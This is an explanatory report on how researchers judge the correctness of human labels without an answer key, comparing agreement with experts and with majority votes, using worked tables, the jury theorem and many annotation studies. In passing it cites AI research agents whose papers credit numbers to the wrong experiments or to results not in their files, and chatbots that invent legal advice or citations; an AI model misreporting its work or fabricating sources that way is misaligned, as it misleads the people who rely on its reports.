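# Measuring how correct human labels are without ground truth: agreement with experts and agreement with the majority

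## What a correct label is when there is no answer key

Much of the data behind AI systems consists of labels that people assign. A radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumour, a crowdworker marks a comment as hateful, or a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use these labels to train and test models, so they need to know how often the labels are right. Most labelling studies have no answer key to check the labels against, and researchers who already had the right answers would seldom need to pay for labels. Researchers therefore compare each person's labels with another set that they have some reason to trust, usually an expert's labels or the majority vote of the participants, and report the agreement as a measure of accuracy.

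An *item* is one thing that needs a label, such as a text, an image or a pair of model answers. A *labeller* is a person who labels items and whose correctness is in question. The *ground truth* of an item is its correct label, if it has one, whether or not anyone knows it. A *reference* is the set of labels a study scores its labellers against, and a *proxy* is a reference used in place of a ground truth nobody has. An *expert reference* comes from a specialist or from the study's author. The *majority label* of an item is the label most of its labellers chose.

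### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match, and anyone with both sets can calculate it. Accuracy is the share of items on which a labeller matches the ground truth. Without the ground truth, researchers can only infer accuracy from the observed agreement and an assumption about how accurate the reference labels are. If the reference is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no items, a labeller who matches it on 90 could be right on all 100, if the 10 mismatches are the items the reference got wrong, or on only 80, if none of them are.

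Medical regulators have long insisted on distinguishing agreement from accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers the case in which a manufacturer compares a new test with a method that does not qualify as a reference standard. The manufacturer may do the usual calculations but must call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", which are measures of accuracy. The agency's reason is that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the new test is not necessarily the one in error.

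The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing the true state of a thing, but it blurs the difference between the method and the truth by listing "ground truth" as a synonym. The best available method can be wrong, and the 2007 guidance allows for reference standards with a known error rate. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a set of guiding principles on the UK government's website, is more careful. It recommends that developers use the best available methods and understand the limits of the resulting reference.

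*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) points out that validity, meaning whether labels capture what they are supposed to capture, cannot be measured directly. Researchers instead use reliability as a proxy, meaning whether repeated labelling gives the same result. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

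The meaning of "correct" therefore needs checking wherever the word appears in a results table. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) had a team of labellers check how 200 machine-learning papers reported the origin of their training labels. One measure of the team's own work was a "mean percent correct", which averaged 73.1% across the questions. It is the share of team members whose first label matched the one the team settled on after discussion, with the team leader having the final say. In one sample row, three labellers answered yes and one answered no, but the final label was no, so the row scores 25%. The team had decent grounds for trusting the discussion over the vote, because most disagreements arose when somebody had found a passage that the others had missed, and the others changed their answers once they saw it. That is a good argument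 for this task, but it would be a poor one for judging a matter of taste, such as how funny a joke is.

### Whether ground truth exists at all

*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a position paper for a machine-learning conference, argues that people build every ground truth through choices that could have gone otherwise. Among its examples is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if the archive held images from before and after the impact, so a new crater could still be labelled "not fresh". The makers of a widely used mushroom dataset put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. Another team trained a model to sort Martian terrain into 14 types and got 74% accuracy. When the team regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser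 classes, a newly trained model reached 92%.

Högberg and colleagues argue that an expert cannot serve as an oracle, who is always right, or as a sensor, who records without interpreting, because medical specialists contradict one another and their own earlier readings of the same case. They also argue that more data may improve a model but would not solve the problem, because the data would still depend on choices.

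The position paper uses "ground truth" to mean a dataset that people treat as true, which this report calls a reference. Its claim is plainly right about references, but it does not follow that items have no correct labels. A mushroom of unknown edibility is either poisonous or not, whichever class people put it in. In the crater case, the correct label itself depends on a human choice. The team defined "fresh" by the images it happened to have, and a different definition would have made a different label correct. People always choose the categories, but tasks differ in how much the facts then determine which label is correct.

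### Facts, rules and judgments

Whether a scan shows a tumour is a matter of fact, even if nobody in the room knows the answer. An expert's label is evidence of it because training makes people better at reading scans, but experts still make mistakes. Geiger and colleagues cite research that puts the error rate of practising radiologists at about 3–5%. A majority label is also evidence if labellers are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently, because the mistakes then tend to cancel out. But a vote doesn't decide a question of fact, so one person with a document can outweigh two without. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) follows this principle. Three people labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and a verdict of supported or refuted took precedence over "not enough information" because it came with a source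 passage. For the importance of the same claims, however, the study used a majority vote.

In other tasks, the correct label is the one that follows from a written rule, as when someone judges whether a chatbot's answer breaks company policy. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls such labelling prescriptive, meaning that the guidelines encode one belief and the labellers apply it, whatever they think themselves. The person who wrote the rule is an obvious choice of reference, because that person knows what it was meant to cover. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), an essay on using human ratings to train chatbots, describes an arrangement in which labellers merely extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for. Designers who disagree with a label then have no reason not to overrule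 it. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off in choosing labellers.

The majority label is evidence of how people who have read the rule understand it. If the majority disagrees with the rule's author, either the labellers misapplied the guidelines or, as Röttger and colleagues note, the guidelines were inadequate. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they based each label on, to make the cause easier to trace.

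Turning a question into a rule task takes a lot of text. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and they agreed with one another 74% of the time on average. The second group was asked whether a post met the criteria for hate speech and was given a short definition, and its agreement was 73%. The third group was given detailed guidelines, and its agreement was 94%. Chance-corrected agreement, which rescales agreement so that zero is what the label frequencies alone would produce, was 0.20, 0.15 and 0.78 respectively. The detailed guidelines made people converge, but agreement among labellers can't show whether they converged on what the guideline writers intended.

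Judging whether something breaks a rule is also different from judging whether it has the features the rule prohibits. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple codes for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. They asked some people whether an item had certain features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and asked others whether the item broke a code that prohibited those features. Logically, the two sets of answers should agree. But for meals and pets, the violation rate derived from the feature answers was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the rate when people judged violations directly. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgments as what a model should learn to reproduce. Someone who thinks that a rule means exactly what it says could instead call those judgments wrong where they differ from the features.

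The hardest case is a judgment on which people may reasonably differ, such as whether a remark is offensive. A labeller can still make a mistake by misreading the remark or pressing the wrong key, but a sincere minority answer is not a mistake. The majority label is evidence of what a population thinks only if the labellers are a fair sample of it, which according to Röttger and colleagues takes dozens of people per item, perhaps hundreds. Even then, the percentage who chose each label is more informative, because a majority label hides the difference between a remark that 55% of people find offensive and one that 95% do. An expert's label is just one more opinion unless the expert has a good sense of what the community thinks.

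Coyne adds a possibility that has nothing to do with evidence. A representative group of labellers might have the standing to decide what a chatbot should say, rather like a small legislature, and in that case their vote makes the answer instead of tracking it. Coyne concludes that on this model, and equally where labellers are there to reveal a population's preferences, neither the designers' own labels nor agreement among labellers is a proper test of quality. (In statistical terms the choice is between one true label per item and one per labeller and item, a choice that Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build into a model of labelling error.)

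A single word can cover more than one of these tasks. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) separates two meanings of "hallucination", the usual name for a chatbot's fabrications. The word can mean an answer with any claim that the supplied reference text does not support, or an answer with a false claim. If a model is given a short reference text, answers correctly and adds a true detail that the text does not contain, the answer is a hallucination only under the first meaning. Two careful labellers using different meanings could disagree on every such answer without either making a mistake.

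People also disagree about which kind of task they face. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two annotators sorted 178 comments from scientific peer reviews, all of which an expert had already judged incorrect, by whether the reviewer had got a fact wrong or shown poor judgment. They could also choose "unclear". They disagreed on 38 comments, and for 17 of those, one annotator chose factual error and the other chose poor judgment.

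### Who "the expert" is

The "expert" or "author" labels that studies use to score labellers may come from any of three kinds of people. A domain specialist, such as a radiologist or a contract lawyer, knows the subject, which matters most when the label is a matter of fact. The author of the study wrote the categories and knows where their boundaries were meant to be, which matters when the label depends on the study's rules, but the author may know no more than anyone else about tumours or contracts. The writer of an item, who might compose a sarcastic message for a test or plant an error in a paragraph, knows what the item was meant to contain. That intention is the *item writer's label*. It can be a poor reference whatever the writer's expertise, because the sarcasm may not come across or the paragraph may contain a second error that the writer never noticed.

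"Expert" can also mean something weaker. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, describe a project whose annotators counted as experts because they were familiar with the task definitions and guidelines. Some reference labels that look human come mostly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people scored 15 of the 54 code directories in its benchmark, and a model tuned to match those scores labelled the other 39. Its authors decline to call the result expert human labels.

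Even when one author supplies all the reference labels, measured agreement depends on which version of those labels is used. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), the first author labelled 120 answers from a test of AI agents that share a memory, and later reviewed those labels. A second person, working blind, matched the original labels on 80% of the answers and the reviewed ones on 96%. On the first pass, the author had labelled 24 answers that consisted of the word "unknown" by the value held in the memory rather than by the answer itself. The second person's labels were the same in both comparisons, but a reader who saw only the 80% figure would judge that person's work quite differently from a reader who saw only the 96%.

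### Ten items and two labellers

In this invented example, ten chatbot answers each need a severity label of 0 (no problem), 1 (a minor problem) or 2 (a serious problem). An expert has labelled all ten. Five other people have too, and the table gives their majority label for each answer. Labellers A and B are being tested. Neither is one of the five, so the majority here is a *peer majority*, which is computed without the labeller being scored.

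| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority of five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Labeller A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Labeller B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The *exact score* is the share of items on which the labeller and the reference give the same label. Against the expert, A scores 80% and B scores 70%. Against the majority, A scores 60% and B scores 90%. Changing the reference reverses their ranking, even though neither labeller's answers change.

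The expert and the majority differ only on items 7 and 8, which the expert calls serious and the majority calls minor. A agrees with the expert on both, and B agrees with the majority. If severity is a matter of fact, such as whether following the chatbot's advice would injure someone, the expert may have seen a danger that five lay readers missed. If a written policy defines "serious", its wording determines the correct label, and the expert may or may not have written the policy. If severity is a matter of how bad the answers seem to the people who use the chatbot, five users may be better evidence than one specialist, though five is not many. On items 3 and 10, the expert and the majority agree, and A is off by two steps, the full width of the scale. B differs from both references only on item 3, by one step. Exact scoring counts one-step and two-step misses the same, whereas giving partial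 credit for near misses would distinguish them.

So who is the better labeller? The forty labels in the table do not settle it.

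## Scoring labellers against an expert's or author's labels

In the ten-answer example, labeller A scored 80% against the expert and labeller B scored 70%. How well these scores measure accuracy depends on the expert. Researchers can learn a good deal about an expert before they score any labellers.

### The procedure and its assumptions

A careful study takes six steps:

1. The researchers choose an expert who has the knowledge or the authority that the task needs.
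2. They write the labelling rules down, try them on practice items and then freeze them.
3. The expert labels the items without seeing the labellers' answers, and the labellers work without seeing the expert's.
4. A second expert labels a random sample of the items from the same rules, blind to the first expert's labels.
5. Weeks or months later, the first expert relabels a sample without seeing the old labels.
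6. The researchers calculate each labeller's exact score against the first expert.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, come close to the full procedure. They checked whether the numbers in papers written by AI research agents came from the experiments the papers credited. One annotator sorted 256 numbers into four classes: traceable to the right result, taken from the wrong source, not found in the agent's files, or not a result at all. The team worked out its rules on a first sample of papers and fixed them before drawing a second. A co-author who had not labelled the first sample then read the written guide and labelled 48 numbers from the second without seeing the first annotator's labels. The first annotator sat in on the session but did not comment on any of the numbers. The two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48. The first annotator also relabelled 20 numbers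 from the first sample, after they had been renamed and shuffled, and gave 15 of them the same label as before. The team used the labels to test software, but the steps would be the same for scoring people.

A score against an expert's labels is a fair guide to accuracy if three assumptions hold. The expert must have the knowledge or authority the task needs, which a second expert or an outside audit can test. The expert must be consistent, which can be tested by having the expert relabel the same items. The expert's errors must also be independent of the labellers' errors. This assumption is the hardest to test, because blinding removes only some of the causes of shared mistakes.

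The third assumption can make a large difference. Suppose an expert and a labeller each mislabel 10 of 100 yes-or-no items. If they never slip on the same item, the labeller scores 80%. If their errors are independent, they slip together on about one item, and the score is about 82%. If they make the same ten errors, the score is 100%. The labeller's accuracy is 90% in all three cases. Mistakes that people tend to make on the same items in the same direction are *correlated errors*, and a score against one expert cannot reveal them. (When errors are independent and researchers know how often the expert is wrong, they can correct the score for it.)

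### Authority over the rules

An author who wrote the categories decides what they mean. For example, Alfaqeeh's team ruled that a value worked out by hand from an experiment's settings counts as a setting. A labeller who disagrees can object to the scheme but hasn't found an error in it.

The author can still misread an item, forget the rule or misapply it. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, four of the first annotator's labels on the second sample broke the team's own written rules. One of them marked a grid spacing, which is a setting, as a traceable result. A review of the labels against the rules, done with an AI assistant, found the four errors, and the annotator corrected them. The second annotator had less say over the categories but had already chosen the correct label in all four cases. The paper reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.75 before the changes, when the two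 annotators matched on 41 of the 48 numbers, and 0.89 afterwards. The corrected labels make the better reference, but the earlier figure is a better guide to how often the first annotator makes mistakes.

The written rule therefore determines which labels are correct, and an author's labels count as correct only when they follow it. An author who changes a category's meaning partway through has created a new rule and needs to relabel the earlier items.

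Authority over the categories does not make a factual label correct, but other specialists can check the reference labels directly. For *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of questions on clinical nutrition in Indonesian, three nutritionists wrote the reference answers. Each worked on different patient reports, so nobody could calculate their agreement. Three raters checked a sample of the answers and flagged roughly one in ten as incorrect or contestable. That share may overstate the errors, since some contestable answers may be right. It may also understate them, because two of the three raters had written reference answers themselves, and a specialist may accept a plausible answer even if they would have written a different one.

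### Relabelling by the same expert

When an expert gives one item two different labels, at least one of them is wrong, provided the item has a single correct label. The expert's average error rate over the two passes is therefore at least half the share of labels that changed. Alfaqeeh's first annotator changed 5 of 20 labels, so their average error rate was at least 12.5%. The result looks worse after correcting for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common way to do this, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. With about 43% agreement expected by chance, the annotator's 75% agreement between passes gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or 0.56.

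Twenty items are too few to estimate the rate precisely, because 15 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true consistency between about 51% and 91%. The direction of the changes is more informative. All five moved towards "wrong source", whereas random slips would have gone both ways. This suggests that the annotator had become stricter, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the original labels were, if anything, too generous.

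Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, report a much less consistent reference. In their study, people sort webcam pictures of Mount Fuji by how visible the mountain is (perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured). One author labelled 2,010 frames in May 2025 to serve as the reference. In August the same author relabelled 232 frames and changed the label on 54% of them. When the old and new labels were both visibility classes, most changes were to a neighbouring class.

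When 22 labellers, mostly students, later worked on the reference frames, their votes matched the reference 49.1% of the time. An author had reproduced only 46% of the earlier labels, but the two figures are probably not comparable. The labellers' figure leaves out their votes for a fifth class, "bad", meant for unusable frames. The author's figure seems to include such frames, since only 161 of the 232 received a visibility class both times. If the other 71 count as changes, the author kept the same label on about two thirds of the 161, and the labellers' agreement was lower than the author's own consistency. Bible and colleagues write "agreement" instead of "accuracy" throughout because a match with one author's labels "measures consistency, not correctness".

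Experts who relabel items to check their own consistency should not be able to remember their first labels. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) used repeats that already existed in its material, a collection of medieval Latin documents whose stock phrases recur word for word. The author, who was the only person to label the documents' grammar, met the same phrases weeks or months apart and had no record of the earlier decisions. Over 286 pairs of decisions, the author chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached the word to the same place in the sentence every time. The paper calls these figures an upper bound,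 because identical phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

An expert who misreads a category the same way every time will pass any relabelling test. Conversely, a changed label may be an improvement. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. Both may have come to read the scale in a similar new way, in which case the second scores would be the better reference.

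### A second expert's labels

Having a second expert label items using only the written rules tests whether someone else interprets those rules the same way as the first expert. The value of this test depends on who the second expert is, what they have already seen, and how many items both experts labelled.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must choose an action, such as whom to email, based on a mixture of trusted and untrusted information. The authors labelled each piece of information as valid, invalid, neutral or excluded for each decision, producing 10,800 labels. Three outside annotators, whom the paper describes as PhD-level, then relabelled 2,400 of these using the annotation guide, without seeing the authors' labels or one another's. A majority of the three settled all but six labels. The authors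 settled those six, which could change the result by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

The outsiders' consensus matched 78.9% of the authors' labels. Liao and colleagues rightly call this figure "descriptive, not an accuracy estimate". Either side could be wrong on the remaining 500 or so labels. The outsiders may have misapplied the rules, which the authors wrote. But the authors also wrote 250 of the 450 tasks, so some of their labels may reflect what they meant an item to contain. All three outsiders gave the same label only 67% of the time, so their consensus is not a firm standard either. The authors kept their own labels for the main analyses. When they reran one secondary analysis with the consensus labels, its main results kept their direction.

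Complete agreement between a second labeller and an author is less common. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts 50 failures of AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety and compliance failures. An engineer at Meta classified 20 incidents from their descriptions and the class definitions, without seeing examples or Bajaj's labels, and agreed with Bajaj on all 20, giving a kappa of 1.00. Bajaj takes this as strong evidence that experts can apply the classes consistently.

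The sample is too small to support such a strong conclusion. Two people who agree 90% of the time would match on all 20 items about one time in eight, and the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate extends down to about 83%. The 20 incidents also came from only five of the six classes, because the sixth had no real incidents, only composites that Bajaj constructed.

There are also reasons to expect the two labellers to think alike. The engineer had written a paper on failures of AI agents, and Bajaj discloses this and cites the paper as closely related work. The two may therefore resolve borderline cases the same way for reasons that aren't in the definitions. In two incidents, a chatbot had invented legal advice or citations, which could count as a fault of the model or as a compliance failure, and both people chose the label based on the consequence. The descriptions may also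 have made the task easy. A simple keyword-matching program reproduces 49 of Bajaj's 50 labels, although Bajaj developed its keywords on those same incidents. The check supports the claim that a specialist from the same line of work can sort these descriptions much as Bajaj does. To find out whether the definitions work for strangers, Bajaj would need more incidents and a labeller with no ties to the work. Even then, agreement would not show that the classes are the right ones.

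The design of the task can also partly explain high agreement. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a second legal expert checked the first expert's verdicts on citations in Chinese legal reports, and their chance-corrected agreement on the overall score for cited laws was 0.93. But one of the three things they judged was whether a cited law exists, which they looked up in a database, so they were bound to agree on it perfectly.

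### Errors the expert shares with others

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that people can agree while misreading a concept in the same way, because they share a flawed assumption or make the same mistake about an ambiguous instruction. An expert and a labeller can do this as easily as two labellers can. The risk grows when one sees the other's work or both rely on the same source.

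Blinding is often incomplete. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), the first author proposed a reference label for each of 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety, and a second author checked each proposal. The paper warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a label one has already seen, and says that the result is not "an independently replicated gold standard". For *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, the second reviewer of 32 agent runs had not seen the first reviewer's new labels but had seen summaries of earlier results and some worked examples. The labels were more independent for *LINEAGE* (2026), which traces how AI papers build on earlier ones. One author labelled 50 papers without seeing the two annotators' labels. The team used the author's labels only to check the annotators and kept them out of the dataset, so they could not bias it towards the author's opinion.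 Their overlap with the two annotators' labels was 0.97 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

AI assistance can also introduce shared errors. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) first used reference labels that two people had produced with the help of a language model, with no record of how they used it. It later replaced these with labels from two outside annotators who worked without AI tools. The two sets agreed on only 31 of 55 items. The AI model may not have caused the difference, since different people produced each set, but a program scored against the first set would have received quite different marks against the second.

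In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an AI model to help make the reference labels. Their tool helps specialists check machine-written explanations of *features*, which are patterns of activity inside a language model. Three specialists sorted features into five categories, including "well-explained" and "noisy activation" (features that respond to examples with nothing in common). To score the specialists, one author and the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled 233 features. The author then read the model's reasons while settling the final labels, but did not see the specialists' labels.

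Kim and colleagues say that this reference reflects the author's interpretation of the categories and is not independent ground truth. Against it, the specialists' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight. The specialists may have made many mistakes, or they may have interpreted the categories differently from the author. The second explanation has some support, because the specialists differed from one another mainly in how strictly they separated "well-explained" from "noisy activation". The author also had more time, about two minutes per feature, while the specialists averaged between half a minute and just over a minute.

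The time the author spent should have improved their labels, but reading the model's reasons may have made those labels less independent. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of their specialists, who read summaries of AI-written explanations before looking at the examples and later reversed three labels. If the author adopted some of the model's mistakes, specialists who labelled those features correctly were marked wrong. An AI labeller similar to the model could also gain marks for repeating those mistakes if it were scored against the same reference.

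### Labellers trained to match the researchers

Researchers can also create shared errors by training labellers to agree with them, often for good reason. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and trained a language model on their choices. In a previous project, labellers had preferred summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. This time the researchers defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and hired labellers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves.

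New labellers practised on a shared set of summary comparisons. For some comparisons, they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest labellers. They then measured how often the labellers' choices matched their own. The agreement rates exclude comparisons where either the labeller or the researchers had no preference, so guessing would give 50%.

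| Whose choices | Agreement (± one standard error, where given) |
|---|---|
| Labellers and researchers, on the comparisons that researchers had labelled most | 77% (± 2) |
| Researchers with each other, on the same kind of comparison | 73% (± 4) |
| Researchers with each other, where they had discussed the comparisons | about 95% |
| Labellers and researchers, estimated for the whole training set | 73% (± 3) |
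| Labellers with each other, in the training set | 72% |
| Single labellers and researchers, where several labellers had made the same comparison | 72% |
| Most common choice of three labellers and researchers | 77% |

The 77% agreement is partly circular, because the researchers had taught the labellers their preferences and removed people who did not learn them. It is still evidence that the training worked, since the labellers were applying those preferences to new summaries. The goal was to match the researchers' taste, so they mostly needed to know whether the training had worked. In a task about facts, agreement would be much weaker evidence that the labels were correct. If a radiologist taught ten trainees a misconception, the trainees would agree with the radiologist more often but become less accurate.

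Adding a new annotator can show how much agreement depends on training. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) had a new annotator join two who had worked on earlier rounds. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Chance-corrected agreement between the newcomer and each of the others was about 0.1. The newcomer may have been bad at the task, but the experienced annotators may also have developed habits that the written rules did not convey. A study that compares only people who trained together would miss such habits.

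In Stiennon's project, the labellers seem to agree with the researchers more than the researchers agree with each other. The difference is only four points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so it may be chance. Even if it is real, it does not mean that the labellers were better judges of summaries. Two researchers can disagree when either applies their shared standard inconsistently, so a labeller who has learned that standard and applies it more consistently would disagree with them less often. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI models used as judges. Two of them agreed with human experts at an average kappa of 0.59 and 0.55, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.48. The paper describes this as alignment with a noisy panel and does not call the models superior. It also set in advance a minimum level of agreement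 among the experts for calling a judge adequate, and the experts did not reach it.

The researchers' 73% agreement rate also limits how reliable one researcher's labels can be as a reference. If one summary in each pair really is better, then one of two researchers is wrong on the 27% of pairs where they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 13.5%. Discussing the comparisons raised agreement to about 95%, but the researchers' opinions were then no longer independent, and discussion can lead a group to agree on a wrong answer.

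Scores also depended on difficulty. Labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient people on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers' agreement with each other varied with difficulty alone, from about 65% to 80%. When labellers are given different items, one with easy items can therefore outscore a better one with hard items.

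Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the labellers who agreed with them least, but this did not improve the reward model, the part of the system that learns to predict which summary people will prefer. A low score against an expert is therefore not enough reason to discard a person's labels. The excluded labels may still have been worse than the rest, since removing them also reduced the amount of data.

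Taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from mistakes that differed between labellers. A vote can correct those mistakes, but not ones that all three labellers learned in training.

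## Scoring labellers against the majority vote

Stiennon's team could compare a vote of three labellers with the researchers' own choices. Many studies have no expert labels, but most of these collect several labels per item, so researchers can use the majority vote as the reference.

### Counting the votes

Several people label each item from the same instructions, without seeing one another's answers, and the researchers calculate how often each labeller matches the majority label.

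The panels are usually small. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2022) cites a survey of language-technology papers in which 57% of the experiments collected three labels per item. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (Meir, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), written with Meta, says that most practical tasks collect three or fewer labels per item because labelling capacity is limited.

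An odd number of labellers prevents ties if there are only two possible labels. For this reason, *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, which models group decisions mathematically, uses only groups with an odd number of members, from 3 to 15. With three or more labels, five people can still split 2–2–1. *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks*, a study of group voting, broke ties at random. That does little harm in a simulation that draws its groups 10,000 times, but in a study of 100 items a few randomly broken ties can change which labeller scores highest. Giving half a point to anyone who chose one of two tied labels produces the same score on average, without the randomness. Researchers can also set aside the items on which no label won more than half the votes. The remaining items are easier, so scores tend to rise, and readers need to know how many items the researchers dropped.

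A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. In *Inconsistencies in rater-based assessments mainly affect borderline candidates*, ten examiners judged four candidates, and the majority passed all four. The study used those verdicts as its gold standard and tested how often pairs of the same examiners would reproduce them. When a random member of the pair decided, two candidates passed every time, a third passed 80% of the time and the fourth only 60%. About six of the ten examiners must have passed the fourth candidate, and another ten examiners might well have failed that candidate. Because the examiners in each pair had also voted on the original verdicts, the pairs probably matched those verdicts more often than outside examiners would have.

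### Leaving out the labeller's own vote

Scores for single labellers have the same problem. Suppose three people label items yes or no, two of them agree on 60% of the items, and the third answers at random. When the two agree, their label is the majority, and the third person matches it half the time. When they disagree, the third person's vote decides the majority, so the third person always matches it. The random guesser therefore scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 70%, against the full majority. Against the peer majority, which leaves out the guesser's own vote, the score is 50%, whether the researchers drop ties or give half a point for them.

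Good labellers get this bonus too, so its main effect is to shrink the differences between labellers' scores. Suppose a careful labeller took the guesser's place and matched the other two on 85% of the items where those two agree. They would score 91% against the full majority, only 21 points above the guesser. Against the peer majority, with ties dropped, the gap would be 35 points.

The bonus from counting a labeller's own vote shrinks as the panel grows, because one vote decides fewer items. If the other members are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a random guesser scores about 71% against the full majority in a panel of three, 63% in a panel of five and 55% in a panel of eleven. Researchers should therefore exclude the labeller's own vote when they have the usual three labels per item.

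Removing one person from a panel with an odd number of labellers leaves an even number of peers, so ties become possible again. For yes/no tasks, researchers can avoid this by collecting four labels per item, so that each labeller has three peers. They can also compare a labeller with each peer separately and average the results, which never produces a tie.

Leaving each labeller's own vote out of the majority also gives each labeller a slightly different reference. In a panel of two careful people and one careless one, the careless person is compared with two careful people, but each careful person is compared with one careful person and one careless one. On crowdwork platforms, where different people label different items, some labellers will have better peers than others.

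### When the majority is right

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is objectively correct, so it doesn't apply to matters of taste. The theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

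Suppose five independent labellers are each right 70% of the time. All five are right on about 17% of items, exactly four on 36% and exactly three on 31%, so the majority is right on about 84%. On items where each labeller is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right on about 32%.

| Number of labellers | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | If each is right 50% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
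|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 50% | 25% |

Votes can help with real tasks too. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues combined radiologists' independent judgments of the same mammograms. The majority recalled more of the patients who had cancer than single radiologists did.

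Even when labellers have good average accuracy, the majority can be wrong on hard items. Suppose labellers are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is again 70%, but a majority of five is now right on 79% of items instead of 84%, so a perfect labeller would score only 79% against it. On the hard items alone, a perfect labeller would score 32%, while a labeller with the typical 40% accuracy would score 54%. With a huge panel, the majority would be right on 75% of items, because it would be right on every easy item and wrong on every hard one.

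The majority can be wrong even about simple facts. Most people wrongly believe that Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada. This example comes from *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, which tests a possible remedy. Researchers ask people to answer a question and predict what share of others will give the same answer. People who hold a correct minority view often know that they are in the minority, and the method uses these predictions to let a minority answer win.

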